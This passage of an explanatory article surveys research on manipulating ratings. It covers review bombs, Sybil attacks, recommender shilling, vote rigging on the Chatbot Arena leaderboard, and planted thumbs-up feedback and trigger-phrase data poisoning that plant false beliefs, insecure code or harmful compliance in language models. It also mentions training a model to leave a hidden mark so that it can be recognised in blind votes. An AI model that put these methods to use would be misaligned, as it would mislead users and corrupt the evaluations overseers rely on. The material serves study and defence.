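The median is even less useful for thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, because it is whichever rating the majority chose. An answer that 51% of raters liked has the same median as one that 99% liked. The breakdown point is still half, but a campaign often needs far fewer votes than that to change the median. If 520 people liked an answer and 480 did not, another 41 thumbs-down reverse the result, and developers often want to compare answers that are similar in quality.

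Training usually depends on the proportion of people who prefer each answer, not just on which answer most people prefer. Under the standard reward model formula, if 70 out of 100 people prefer answer A to answer B, and the data contain no other evidence about the two, A's score will be ln(70/30), or 0.85, higher than B's. If 50 campaigners then vote for B, the split becomes 70 to 80 and A's score falls to 0.13 below B's.

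### What honest voting means

A plain average like Metacritic's gives people a reason to exaggerate, which a median also removes. Suppose five people want a game's score to be 2, 5, 7, 8 and 9. The mean is 6.2, and the person who wants an 8 can raise it to 6.6 by reporting a 10. The median is 7. It would stay at 7 if that person reported a 10, and it would fall if they reported anything under 7.

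Moulin (1980), in *On strategy-proofness and single peakedness*, studied the general case, in which each voter has one favourite outcome, likes other outcomes less the further they are from it on either side, and reports only the favourite. A rule is strategyproof if no voter can ever do better by misreporting. Suppose a strategyproof rule also treats voters alike and never picks an outcome when another would be better for some voters and worse for none. Moulin proved that every such rule takes the median of the voters' reports and some fixed ballots, with fewer fixed ballots than voters. Under such a rule, no group can misreport together in a way that benefits all its members.

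This protects a score from exaggeration but not from protest. In Moulin's model, voters are honest if they report where they want the score to end up, which may differ from how good they think the product is. A *Helldivers 2* player who loved the game but wanted its score at zero until Sony gave in would be voting honestly by giving it a zero. The median would limit such players' influence only while they were a minority of the raters.

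### One person with many accounts

A limit of one vote per account works only if people cannot easily open more accounts. *The Sybil Attack*, a 2002 paper by John Douceur of Microsoft Research, gives the standard analysis. It covers networks in which computers deal with strangers and no central authority checks who they are. Douceur distinguished entities, the actual participants, from identities, which are what the others see. One entity can present many identities, and he proved four results about how hard this is to prevent.

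If the network tests newcomers by making them spend a resource such as computing power, an attacker with *g* times the minimum required can pass as *g* participants. If it tests them one after another, the attacker can reuse the same resource each time and create unlimited identities. If it accepts anyone vouched for by *q* existing members, a group of *q* attackers can vouch for an unlimited number of invented newcomers. And if the vouching members run their tests at different times, even one weak attacker can pass as several participants.

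If each bad participant can run *g* identities, a system that can tolerate a share φ of bad identities can tolerate only a share of about φ/*g* of bad participants. For example, if a score stays reliable with up to 20% false accounts and each bad participant can run five, then bad participants can make up only about 4% of the people.

App stores and AI companies are central authorities, so Douceur's impossibility result does not apply to them directly. They can require a phone number or a payment. His result about reusing resources still explains why some of these checks fail. A purchase is a good test if the store does not refund it. If it does, one person can buy a game, review it, get the money back and buy it again from another account. Free chatbot trials have the same weakness.

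Perfect identity checks would do little against most of the well-known review bombs, though, because the people in them were mostly real.

### Fake neighbours in a recommender

An attacker may need very few accounts if a system relies on only some of its users at a time. Lam and Riedl (2004), in *Shilling Recommender Systems for Fun and Profit*, tested this on data from MovieLens, a film recommendation site that their research group ran. The data held about a million ratings by 7,463 users. One of the two methods they tested predicts how much you will like a film from the ratings of the 20 people whose tastes are most similar to yours, among those who have rated it:

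prediction = your average rating + Σ (similarity × (neighbour's rating of the film − neighbour's average rating)) / Σ similarity

Suppose your average rating is 3.5 and all 20 neighbours are equally similar to you. If they rated the film half a point below their own averages, the prediction is 3.0. If fake accounts then replace ten of them and rate the film 1.4 points above their own averages, the prediction rises to 3.95. The attacker has to outnumber only your neighbours, not the thousands of other users. If only seven people have rated an obscure film, 13 of the 20 neighbour places may be empty.

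Lam and Riedl added up to 100 fake users, who rated every film near its known average, except for 22 target films, which they gave the maximum rating. Before the attack, an average of 0.57 target films appeared in each user's top 40. With 100 fake users, about 1.3% of all users, the figure rose about nineteenfold, to around 11. Fake users whose ratings weren't based on individual films' averages raised it almost as much.

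The site's operators might not have noticed the attack, because it didn't target most films and so raised the average prediction error across all films by only 0.019 stars. A company that monitors only the overall quality of its chatbot's answers could likewise miss a campaign about one subject.

Lam and Riedl's other method, which compares films instead of people, was much less affected: the same 100 fakes raised its predictions for the target films by 0.47 of a star, against 1.30 for the method that compares people. When cruder fakes were used to push the target films down, it recommended those films more often, for reasons Lam and Riedl could not fully explain. *Manipulation Robustness of Collaborative Filtering Systems* (Yan and Van Roy, 2009) likewise found that nearest-neighbour methods can be very easy to manipulate and that certain linear methods are relatively robust.

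### Making raters earn their influence

Paul Resnick and Rahul Sami proposed a defence in 2007 that does not try to identify fake accounts at all. Their influence limiter, which they summarize in a 2008 letter, gives each account almost no influence at first and more as its ratings prove useful. Resnick and Sami, in *Manipulation-Resistant Recommender Systems through Influence Limits*, describe it for a recommender that makes predictions for one person, or for a group of people who all get the same recommendations:

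1. When an account rates an item, the system records how much this changes the prediction.
2. When the person receiving the prediction later rates the item, the system checks whether the change made the prediction better or worse.
3. On the next item, the most harm the account can do is the total good it has done so far plus a small allowance, *c*/*n*.

An attacker with up to *n* fake accounts can therefore do at most *c* of net damage, measured in the system's units of error. If *c* = 10 and *n* = 1,000, a new account can do at most 0.01 of harm. If its first rating improves a prediction by 0.05, the limit rises to 0.06. An attacker can build up influence with useful ratings and then use it to submit a dishonest one, but the harm can be little more than the improvement the account has already made.

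The rule also discards some useful information from honest newcomers. Resnick and Sami proved that the loss from each genuine rater grows in proportion to log(*n*/*c*), and that no equally robust system can avoid a loss of that order in the worst case. In the example, preparing for 100,000 fakes instead of 1,000 would double the loss. A system that had to withstand an unlimited number of fakes would have to discard all information from genuine raters.

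The check in step 2 assumes that the recipient eventually gives an honest rating. This is reasonable for films but harder to arrange for a chatbot, where two users seldom rate the same answer to the same question. The method also measures only the immediate effect of a rating, so it can miss an attacker who uses one rating to set up later errors. It doesn't stop loyal customers from protesting either, because their long records of useful ratings give them influence that they can use up in one campaign.

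### Agreement across camps

Community Notes, the system that the social network X uses to add context to misleading posts, discounts one-sided support instead. Volunteers write notes and rate one another's, and X shows a note publicly only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The core of its published method predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = μ + *i*(rater) + *i*(note) + *f*(rater) × *f*(note)

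μ is the general average, *i*(rater) measures how generous the rater is, and the two *f* numbers place the rater and the note on a scale of viewpoints. The software estimates all of them from past ratings. If a note's supporters all come from one side, the last term accounts for their enthusiasm. The remaining term, *i*(note), measures the note's appeal regardless of viewpoint, and X uses it to decide whether to show the note.

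As a simplified example, suppose 1,000 raters from one camp and 100 from another rate two notes. Note A has the approval of 90% of the large camp and 10% of the small one, while Note B has the approval of 70% of each. A wins a plain count by 83% to 70%. If the two camps sit at equal distances on either side of zero and all raters are equally generous, the formula gives A an appeal of 50% and a slant of 40 points, and B an appeal of 70% and no slant, so B wins. Recruiting another 10,000 people from the large camp would barely help A.

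This works if past ratings reveal who belongs to which camp and the current dispute divides people along the same lines. A patient attacker could rate like a member of the other side for months and then vote with their own. The rule also doesn't discount complaints that cut across the usual camps, which is often an advantage. Much of the anger at *The Last of Us Part II* was political, so the rule would probably have discounted it. Sony's account requirement annoyed *Helldivers 2* players of every political persuasion, so their complaint would have counted in full.

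### When a model learns from the data

The rules described so far protect a score or a ranking. When a company trains a model on data from its users, a small group of them may be able to change how the model behaves in one narrow situation without affecting its average performance. *Algorithmic Collective Action in Machine Learning* (Hardt, Mazumdar and colleagues, 2023) calculates how large the group has to be.

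In their model, a share α of users agree to change their data and the rest behave as usual, so the company trains on a mixture:

training data = α × (the group's data) + (1 − α) × (ordinary data)

The group wants the trained system to give a certain label to anything that carries a certain signal, such as a hidden mark in a video. Its members add the signal to their own data along with the label they want. For a system that learns the mixture perfectly, the group's chance of success is at least:

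1 − Δ × ξ × (1 − α)/α

The symbol ξ is the share of ordinary data that carries the signal, and Δ measures, from 0 to 1, how strongly those data favour another label. For each version of the signal, the group succeeds if its data outweigh the ordinary data that favour another label. When the signal is rare, few ordinary data carry it, so the group has little to outweigh.

In the hardest case, Δ = 1, a group that supplies 0.1% of the data succeeds at least 90% of the time if one ordinary record in 10,000 carries the signal. If one in 100 carries it, the group needs to supply 9.1% of the data for the same guarantee. A group therefore needs much less data to teach a model an odd reaction to a rare phrase than to change how it answers a common question.

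Hardt and colleagues tested the theory by training a language model to tag almost 30,000 freelancers' résumés with ten computing skills. The group achieved nearly perfect success by altering the text and labels of fewer than 100 résumés, but needed a few hundred when it could alter only the text. A chatbot user who writes the question and then rates the answer controls roughly both the text and the label, although a thumbs-down is a much cruder label than a skill.

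The calculation assumes that the group acts in unison. *Sync or Sink* (Karan and Vincent, 2025) found that success can drop from 100% to just under 60% when members carry out the plan sloppily. *A Statistical Framework for Algorithmic Collective Action with Multiple Collectives* (Battiloro, Greiner and colleagues, 2026) added other groups to the model. Allies who want the same label for the same signal strengthen a group's guarantee, while rivals who push another label weaken it in proportion to their size, much as counter-bombing weakens a review bomb. *The Role of Learning Algorithms in Collective Action* (Ben-Dov et al., 2024) found that the company's choice of training method also strongly affects a group's effective size.

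### Training methods that resist strategic raters

Hardt and colleagues' model covers systems that sort things into categories. In RLHF, which has to combine people's tastes, a single dishonest rater can sometimes gain a lot. In an example adapted from *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025), Ann cares only about how detailed an answer is, and Bob only about how friendly it is. Style A scores 0.5 on both qualities. Style B scores 0.75 for detail and 0 for friendliness. If both rate honestly, A totals 1.0 and B totals 0.75, so the company chooses A. But if Ann rates as though she disliked friendliness as much as Bob likes it, their ratings of friendliness cancel out, and the company chooses B based on detail alone. Ann gains 0.25 and Bob loses 0.5.

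Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that for one existing method, a single strategic rater can make the result almost arbitrarily bad. They also proved that with *k* raters, any strategyproof method (one where raters can't gain by rating dishonestly) achieves at most 1/*k* of the best possible total satisfaction in the worst case. The proof builds on a classic voting theorem that a strategyproof rule must either always follow one particular voter or always choose between the same two options.

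Both results concern worst cases, and the researchers avoided the second by making extra assumptions. Their method estimates each rater's tastes separately, takes the median across raters for each quality, and chooses the behaviour that does best when the estimates are as unfavourable as the data allow. A rater's possible gain from lying then shrinks with the square root of the number of comparisons, so quadrupling them halves it.

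The assumptions suit paid raters better than the public. Each person must judge a large, varied set of examples chosen by someone else, while a chatbot user rates a few answers of their own choosing, far too few to estimate anyone's tastes. The company must also be able to adjust each quality of an answer independently. And the guarantee covers one person who lies while everyone else's ratings stay the same, but in a campaign many people coordinate their ratings. *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) describes an older approach, paying people in ways that reward truthful opinions even when nobody can check them, but companies don't pay ordinary users for a thumbs-up.

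Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) proved a more reassuring result about ordinary RLHF in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*. When a company pools everyone's comparisons, the trained model has the same average effect on each person's welfare as a lottery that, for each question, picks one of its raters and answers as that person would. If raters always choose the answer they like better, they gain nothing by exaggerating, because a comparison records which answer they chose but not how strongly they preferred it.

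The two papers disagree less than they seem to. Ann could cheat because the method in the example estimated how strongly she felt and then maximized the total. The lottery ignores strength of feeling, so it can badly hurt a minority who care a lot about something that barely matters to the majority. Wojtowicz and colleagues also assume that people's tastes are linear in known features and that users ask the same questions as those in the training data.

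If the lottery result holds approximately for a real chatbot, a group's share of the influence equals its share of the ratings. The group of 1,000 would have 9.1% of the influence overall and 95% on its chosen question. Developers may also tune a model to give its highest-rated answer nearly every time. The group's 9.1% share would then often change nothing, but its 95% share would be enough to decide the answer to its chosen question.

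### Do rules against campaigns also silence sincere minorities?

Most of the defences above, and Valve's exclusion of marked periods, discount people for rating alike. But people also rate alike because they have the same problem. Suppose an update makes a chatbot's answers unreadable for the screen-reader software that blind people use. A thousand blind users compare notes on a mailing list, and all of them click thumbs-down that day. The general argument runs as follows:

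1. An automatic rule can respond only to what the company records, such as ratings, times and account histories. It has no access to motives.
2. The records give a campaign away only because its members rate the same things in the same way at about the same time.
3. People who sincerely share a grievance often do that too.
4. So for many campaigns there could be a sincere minority whose records look the same.
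5. A rule has to treat identical records identically.
6. Therefore a rule that discounts the campaign will also discount that minority.

The step from shared habits to identical records is the weakest in the argument. A chatbot's logs include the conversations that people rated, so a company can check whether a fault that a thousand people complain about appears there. But campaigners can also complain about real faults, and the text of a single review barely helped Ribeiro's software detect whether it belonged to a review bomb. Resnick and Sami's proof about lost information establishes a narrower version of the argument. Their system cannot quickly distinguish an informed rater from one who guesses at random, so it has to restrict both.

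Discounting coordinated ratings can be defended as a statistical correction that insults nobody. If a score is meant to estimate average opinion among users, ratings with a common cause carry less information than independent ones. When each pair among *N* ratings has a correlation ρ, they are worth about *N* / (1 + (*N* − 1) × ρ) independent ratings. With a correlation of 0.05, a thousand ratings are worth about 20. This is a good reason to discount them when estimating average opinion, but it doesn't address the blind users' complaint, which was never about the average user. The argument also fails if ratings are votes that entitle each person to an equal say.

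It is better to ask whose experience a rating predicts. The influence limiter tracks raters' influence separately for each person who receives recommendations, so blind users' ratings can gain a great deal of influence over what other blind users see but little over what everyone else sees. Steam's separate scores for each language are a cruder version of this. A chatbot could do the same wherever it can identify which kind of user it is serving, and the minority's agreement would then count in the minority's favour.

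Some decisions have to be the same for everybody, though, and the argument still mostly applies to them. A company can set a floor below which no rater's satisfaction may fall. When Wojtowicz and colleagues tried this on the preferences of 2,387 people who had compared chatbot answers, the floor protected everyone who would otherwise have fallen below it but lowered average satisfaction somewhat. But a floor gives extra weight to whoever appears least satisfied, so campaigners have a reason to pose as an injured minority. Kleine Buening and colleagues proved that a related method, which maximizes the satisfaction of the worst-off rater, can be manipulated.

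The argument therefore holds for automatic rules that use little besides the ratings, but a company doesn't have to rely on such a rule alone. If it leaves the thousand thumbs-down out of its training data, it can still ask someone to test the update with a screen reader.

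## Experiments on rigging votes in AI leaderboards

The makers of Chatbot Arena have published many of its past votes, so researchers can add fake votes to a private copy of the leaderboard and see how the ranking changes. Two teams reported doing this in January 2025. Both found that a few hundred extra votes could sometimes raise a model's rank, though larger moves took thousands. Neither team tampered with the live site, which already had some defences and has since added more.

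### How Arena ranks models

Chatbot Arena, where visitors choose between the answers of two unnamed models, was later renamed LMArena and is now called Arena. Under the current rules, set out in Arena's *Live and Community-Driven LLM Evaluation* (2026), a model needs at least 1,000 votes to appear on the leaderboard.

Arena turns the votes into scores with the same formula that reward models use, which dates from 1952 and is called the Bradley–Terry model. It puts the scores on the scale used for chess ratings:

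P(A beats B) = 1 / (1 + 10^((R_B − R_A)/400))

R_A and R_B are the scores of models A and B. If A has 1,500 points and B has 1,400, voters should prefer A's answer about 64% of the time. If A leads by only 10 points, the figure is 51.4%.

Arena's software calculates the scores that best fit all the votes at once, so a vote between A and B also slightly affects other models' scores. If B loses, for example, other models' earlier wins over B count for less.

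Most public models have the same chance of appearing in a comparison, but Arena may show new and leading models more often. It then weights the votes to correct for this.

### Two simulated attacks

Hiding the models' names gives only limited protection against vote rigging, because models have recognizable habits of wording. In *Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025), Yangsibo Huang, Nasr and colleagues trained simple software that could identify a chosen model's answers with more than 95% accuracy if the models were asked suitable questions. Three of the researchers had helped write the paper that introduced Chatbot Arena.

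They then added simulated votes to about 1.7 million real ones. Their attacker voted for or against one model whenever the software, which had a 5% error rate, recognized it, and skipped every other comparison. They assumed that no defence blocked or discarded any of these votes.

| Model and change in rank | Votes needed | Conversations needed |
|---|---|---|
| ChatGPT-4o, 1st to 2nd | 557 | 35,000 |
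| Gemini 1.5 Pro, 2nd to 1st | 696 | 45,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 4th | 322 | 18,000 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet, 5th to 1st | 3,127 | 206,000 |
| LLaMA-13B, 129th to 125th | 381 | 24,000 |

The numbers in the last column are much larger because each model appeared in only about 1.6% of comparisons, and the attacker had to start a conversation to find out which models were in it. Models with many votes were harder to move. It took 3,125 hostile votes to push GPT-4o, which had more than 77,000 votes, from third to fourth, but only 454 to push Gemini 1.5 Pro, which had about 20,000, from second to third.

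*Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging* (Min, Pang and colleagues, 2025) showed that votes in the comparisons this attacker skipped can also help the target, because all the scores are linked. The attacker in that paper voted in every comparison and chose whichever result would help the target most.

The experiments used about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. Casting 20,000 rigged votes raised the target model by about ten places on average when the attacker knew every model's name. An attacker who voted only when the target appeared raised it by four. The target rose five or six places even if it never appeared in the new comparisons. Adding 100,000 votes from other users reduced the gain by only about one place.

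Min and colleagues also ran a more realistic test with 25 models, about 23,000 past votes and software that had to guess the models' names. The average gain was five places for an attacker with the full voting history and three for one who could see only the public scores. Publishing votes lets outsiders check Arena's work, but it also seems to help attackers.

The two studies count votes differently, which makes their figures look further apart than they are. Min and colleagues count every comparison as a vote, including those the simpler attacker skips. Only about 310 of their 20,000 votes would have involved a given target model. That attacker therefore moved its target up four places with roughly 310 useful votes, close to the 381 that moved LLaMA-13B up four places in the other study. Min and colleagues write that hundreds of votes can be enough for their stronger method, but most of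 their reported results use 20,000.

### Why so few votes are enough

Suppose a model has won half of its 20,000 votes against opponents of equal strength. Another 400 wins would raise its win rate to 51% and its score by about 7 points. A user comparing its answers with another model's would hardly notice a difference that small, but it would move the model up a place if the model ranked just above it was only 5 points ahead.

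A small change in score can swap the ranks of any two closely scored models on a leaderboard, whereas Steam's review labels change only at a few fixed percentages. New models are especially easy to manipulate because they have fewer votes. Adding 20 wins to a model with 1,000 votes raises its score as much as adding 400 to one with 20,000.

Later work found an even more fragile ranking. Jenny Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, searched 57,477 Chatbot Arena votes for the ones whose removal would change the ranking most. Removing two changed the leader from one version of GPT-4 to another, and removing three changed which models were in the top five.

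In both decisive votes, the second-placed model lost to much weaker ones, ranked 43rd and 45th. Upsets matter more because a result moves a score roughly in proportion to how unexpected it is. A model with a 90% chance of winning loses about 1.8 times as much from a defeat as one with a 50% chance.

The researchers searched for the two votes whose removal would most affect the ranking, but an attacker can only add votes, so the result does not mean that two fake votes could change the leader. The swap would also matter little to anyone choosing a model, because the two versions of GPT-4 were practically tied.

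Close competition explains much of the fragility, which also affects rankings outside AI. Removing 17 of nearly 110,000 games from a similar ranking of NBA teams also changed the leader. MT-bench, a test in which experts judged answers to 80 carefully written questions, was much more robust. Changing its leader required removing 92 of 3,355 votes, or 2.7%.

A leaderboard can partly solve this by showing where the order is uncertain. In the simplified example, the usual 95% margin of error is about 5 points either way with 20,000 votes and 22 points with 1,000. Arena can treat models as tied when their ranges overlap. In July 2025, it adopted a new weighting method that widened the ranges and produced more ties, according to its *Leaderboard Changelog* (2026). Even with ties, dropping a small fraction of the votes removed a model from sole first place on some leaderboards that Jenny Huang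 and colleagues tested.

### What defences add to an attacker's costs

Yangsibo Huang and colleagues divide the cost of an attack into three parts:

total cost = accounts × price per account + conversations × cost per conversation + cost of the recognition software

Without defences, the attacker needs only one account and conversations cost almost nothing, so the attack costs about $440, nearly all of it for the software. Requiring a login makes each account more expensive, and limiting each account's use forces the attacker to buy more accounts. CAPTCHAs add to the cost of each conversation.

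Moving Gemini from second to first took 45,000 conversations. If accounts cost $1 and each allows 100 conversations, an attacker needs 450 accounts, which add $450 to the cost. Login requirements and per-account limits therefore offer little protection when accounts are cheap.

Refusing to count repeated questions looks far more effective. The study estimates that preparing software to recognize answers to each new question would cost about $2.20, or $99,000 for this attack. The true cost would probably be much lower, because Min and colleagues found that their software could still raise a model's rank using questions it had not seen in training.

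Anomaly tests look for accounts whose votes differ from those of ordinary users. The version tested by Yangsibo Huang and colleagues flags an account if fewer than 1% of honest accounts would look as unusual, so it would wrongly flag about 1,000 of every 100,000 honest voters. The test catches attackers who vote at random when their target model is absent, but not those who follow the public ranking. Arena could detect the second group by publishing slightly wrong scores, because their votes would reflect the errors. Larger errors would make these attackers easier to detect but would also make the leaderboard less accurate for everyone else.

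Min and colleagues also tried discarding votes for unlikely winners, such as models with less than a 30% chance of winning. This cut the attacker's gain from about ten places to six or seven. But the rule would also discard honest votes. If 25% of honest voters preferred the weaker of two models, Arena would discard their votes and make the stronger model look unbeatable.

Before these studies, Arena had bot protection, usage limits and checks for malicious users, and it was adding logins and CAPTCHAs when the first study appeared. Arena still invites people in its *FAQ* to vote as often as they like, so any limits are probably too high for most users to notice.

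Arena later tightened its filters. Since July 2025 it has discarded around 10% of votes because too many conversations repeated the same questions. It also drops votes from conversations in which the user tried to make a model reveal its identity, which are under 4% of the total. In September 2025 it began removing votes from users with statistically unusual patterns, mainly to exclude arbitrary votes. Careless votes can also change the rankings. Jenny Huang and colleagues cite a case study in which replacing 10% of the votes with random ones moved two models by up to five places.

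In January 2026 Arena began applying its filters more consistently, and the rankings changed very little. This is mildly reassuring, but the rankings would also have changed little if the filters could not recognize rigged votes. In May Arena began counting votes from comparisons that it inserts into some ordinary chats. The extra votes should make each fake vote count for less.

Most of these defences target one person with many accounts, not a crowd of real people. If 129 models appear equally often, a group needs about 26,000 comparisons to cast 400 votes on one of them. Split among 1,000 people, that is 26 comparisons each, which a reasonable limit would allow. They would still have to recognize the model, and would make more mistakes without special software. But they could all pass a login check, and Yangsibo Huang and colleagues concede that hiring enough real users could defeat their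 defences.

### What has happened on the live site

When Yangsibo Huang and colleagues published their study, Arena knew of no attempt to manipulate its rankings. An anonymous forum user has claimed to have shifted the rankings with automated votes and made more than $10,000 by betting on the result. Arena replied that it filters out such votes. The post later disappeared, and the claim remains unconfirmed.

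Prediction markets give people a financial motive to rig the votes. On Polymarket, people can bet on which company will have the best AI model at the end of 2026. Arena's text ranking at noon Eastern time on 31 December will settle the bet, according to Castle's *Will prediction markets turn your platform into a bot target*. Castle sells bot detection and has an interest in raising the alarm, but the incentive exists regardless of what Castle says. A bettor with no ties to an AI company could profit from a false ranking even if it lasted only until the bet was settled.

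Something similar may have happened to Spotify in June 2026, when artificial streams briefly put a song at the top of its daily US chart. Spotify removed more than 500,000 streams and moved the song to fourth, but Kalshi, another betting site, had already settled its bets using the original ranking. Nobody has shown that a bettor paid for the streams.

The best-documented distortion of Arena's ranking came from private testing rather than fake votes. *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) found that a few companies had privately tested several versions of a model and could choose which scores to publish. Meta tested 27 versions before releasing Llama 4. If 27 versions were equally good and each received 2,000 votes, luck alone would make the highest scorer look roughly 15 points better than it was, about twice the gain from 400 extra wins in the earlier example.

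LMArena said in *Our Response to 'The Leaderboard Illusion' Writeup* that fresh votes quickly remove this bias. It still lets companies test several versions of a model, but since September 2025 it has marked scores from these tests as preliminary until enough people have voted after the model's release. That should limit how long a lucky score lasts, though many people may see the ranking before it settles.

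### Where the simulations fall short

In the basic simulations, every fake vote counted and the attacker could see the effect immediately. On the live site, Arena can discard votes without telling the voter, so an attacker might vote for weeks without knowing whether any of the votes counted. A simulation also cannot show how quickly Arena's staff would notice a campaign and correct the ranking.

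The numbers of votes needed to change a ranking are also out of date. They come from leaderboards of older models, compiled before Arena changed its weighting and filters, and they depend on how close the models' scores were. In the first three weeks of October 2026, Arena added models to its leaderboards on about two days out of three, so recognition software would need frequent updating. In one test, Min and colleagues added five unfamiliar models to the 25 that their software knew, and the software could still raise a target's rank, but a year of new releases would add many more than five.

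The simulations may understate how effectively an AI company could rig votes for its own model. An outsider has to use an answer's wording to guess which model wrote it, while the company can compare the answer with its own records or train the model to leave a hidden mark.

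## Experiments in which planted feedback changes a model

Rigging Arena's votes can change a model's rank but not its answers. Planted feedback, meaning ratings given to change what a model learns, could change the answers for everyone who uses the model. Researchers have tested this on fairly small models by training them on a mix of planted and ordinary ratings. A few hundred planted ratings clearly changed the model's preferences in some tests but had very little effect in others.

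### An attacker with a text box and two buttons

In most earlier experiments, the attacker could not only rate the model's answers but also write them, which no chatbot user can do. The attacker in *LLM Hypnosis* (Hilel, Choshen and colleagues, 2025; since revised and retitled) could only type questions and click thumbs-up or thumbs-down on the answers, as a user can.

The attacker words a request so that the model sometimes produces a false statement and sometimes an ordinary one, then upvotes the false statement or downvotes the ordinary one. The company later trains the model on these ratings along with everyone else's. The attacker needs both kinds of answer because training would have little to strengthen if the model always produced the false statement.

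The researchers trained Zephyr, an open model with 7 billion parameters, using KTO, a method that learns from thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings of single responses. They made up two animals, the wag and the drizzle, and tested whether the model would pick a planted description over an ordinary answer. They ran similar tests with false financial news, such as a sudden jump in American unemployment, and with code that doesn't check whether a program has connected to the genuine server.

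| Planted content | Planted examples | Ordinary examples | Chosen before | Chosen after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Invented animals | 200 | 1,800 | 5% | 51% or 65% |
| False news | 100 | 10,000 | 34% | 73% |
| Insecure code | 2,000 | 3,000 | 0–3% | 53% |

The model chose the invented animals 65% of the time when the attacker's requests also contained the plain question that other users would later ask, and 51% when they did not. When the attacker could write the answers directly, the rate was 97%. Limiting the attacker to the two buttons therefore weakened the attack, though less than companies might have hoped.

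The 34% baseline for false news is high because a model this small often gets facts wrong without any planted examples. There is also some doubt about the 73%, because the first version of the paper attached it to 1,000 planted examples, not 100. A count of 100 fits the other results better, since the same version reports success rates of 75% to 87% with 250 to 1,000 planted examples.

The model's score on a short test of general knowledge stayed at around 60% despite the planted ratings. A company that checked only its model's overall ability would have seen nothing wrong, much like a film site that tracks only its average prediction error.

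### Open-ended answers and other training methods

A multiple-choice test of this kind records to which of two statements the model assigns the higher probability. If training raises the chance of a false sentence from one in a million to three in a million, while the chance of the true sentence stays at two in a million, the test counts the attack as a success, even though a user who asked the question would almost never see either sentence.

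When Hilel and colleagues tested open-ended answers, invented facts appeared in only 16% of them, even when half of the training data was planted. No campaign is likely to supply half of a large company's ratings. Another model, GPT-4o, graded the answers, giving 70% of the weight to whether an answer repeated a planted claim and 30% to subtler signs of influence. An answer needed a score of at least 0.4 out of 1 to count, so one that only hinted at the claim could not qualify.

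Insecure code did appear in 60% of open-ended answers. One likely reason for the difference is that insecure code takes only a small change to what the model can already write, while an invented animal requires a whole claim found nowhere else in the model's training. If so, planted feedback is more dangerous when it encourages an existing bad habit than when it is meant to teach something new.

The open-ended results are not directly comparable with the multiple-choice ones. For the open-ended experiments, the researchers had to train more gently, and went through the data three times instead of once, because the model otherwise tended to break down.

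The effects were far smaller, at 11% and 5%, when the team kept the same model and data but replaced KTO with DPO, which learns from pairs of answers. The researchers matched the DPO settings to the KTO runs as closely as they could, so some of the gap could come from settings that did not suit DPO. Even so, a company that trains mainly on comparisons cannot take the 65% as an estimate of its own risk.

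These results come from one model, two invented animals, four false headlines and one coding flaw. The researchers did not filter the ratings before training, and they acknowledge that commercial providers may already filter theirs. The experiment shows that a user's thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings can put a specific false preference into a model, but it gives only a weak idea of how often this would work on a chatbot in use.

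### Does the number of planted ratings matter, or their share?

The most worrying claim in the paper is that the number of planted examples matters more than their share of the data. If the number decides the outcome, ratings from a chatbot's millions of other users would not weaken a small group's influence, and a larger company would be no safer than a smaller one.

The model chose the false news 85% of the time when a third of the feedback was planted (1,000 examples among 2,000 ordinary ones), and still did so 73% of the time when about 1% was planted (100 among 10,000). Hilel and colleagues describe the ordinary feedback as coming from unrelated conversations. That is probably why it gave so little protection, since ratings of answers about recipes and algebra don't contradict a false claim about unemployment.

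This agrees with the calculation by Hardt and colleagues, in which a group has to outweigh only the ordinary data that carry the same signal. But the experiment included no opposing feedback, such as thousands of users rating truthful answers about unemployment, which would have pushed the other way. The group's share of the data would probably still matter for a claim about, say, a famous politician, because many other people rate answers on the same subject. The ordinary examples were also a weak counterweight by design, because they came from a data set on which Zephyr had already trained, and the researchers expected them to change little.

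The strongest evidence that the number of planted examples matters, rather than their share of the data, comes from an earlier stage of training, when a model learns from huge collections of text. Souly, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples*, trained 72 models with 600 million to 13 billion parameters. They planted documents in which a particular phrase preceded gibberish, to test whether the trained models would produce gibberish after that phrase. Planting 100 documents did not work, but 250 worked at every size, although the largest models were trained on more than 20 times as much clean text as the smallest. For the 13-billion-parameter models, the 250 documents made up 0.00016% of the training text.

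They found the same pattern in fine-tuning, the later and much smaller stage in which developers adjust a finished model's behaviour. When they taught Llama 3.1 8B to comply with harmful requests that contained a trigger phrase, raising the number of clean examples from 1,000 to 100,000 made hardly any difference. Tests on GPT-3.5 Turbo gave similar results.

Souly and colleagues offer two reasons. Larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the greater dilution. A model may also need a certain number of training steps on planted data to learn the planted behavior, regardless of how many clean steps come in between. The attackers in the study had a big advantage over someone who can only rate answers with a thumbs button, because they could write the bad answers themselves. They also used rare phrases for which the clean text had no contrary examples. Further training on clean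 data slowly weakened the effect, and the study did not test whether it would last through all the training that a commercial model goes through.

Share matters more when the damage is general. In Halder, Dey and Pehlevan (2026), in *A Solvable Theory of Pre-training Data Poisoning*, the question is how much worse a model predicts ordinary text after some of its training text has been corrupted. The measured damage roughly followed this formula:

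damage ≈ C × (share of bad data)^a

C and *a* are constants for a given model and amount of training. Doubling the share of bad documents multiplies the damage by 2^a, so the damage would double if *a* were 1. The number of bad documents matters only as a share of the data. A campaign to make a chatbot worse at everything would therefore need a substantial part of the data, while one to produce a single odd reaction might not.

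*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (2026), however, cites a proof by Nika and colleagues that an attacker who adds preference data may need a large amount of it to mislead a model trained by RLHF on a fixed dataset. This need not contradict the experiments, since the amount required presumably depends on how much of the model's behaviour the attacker wants to change. But it is a reason not to assume that a few hundred ratings are always enough.

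None of these studies tested planted thumbs ratings on a model near the size of the leading commercial ones. The closest evidence on the effect of size comes from other kinds of planted data. *Phantom Transfer* (2026) measured models' opinions of 30 public figures. Planted training examples changed more of these opinions in a 27-billion-parameter model than in smaller versions, but the changes were less predictable.

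### Users whose approval is easy to win

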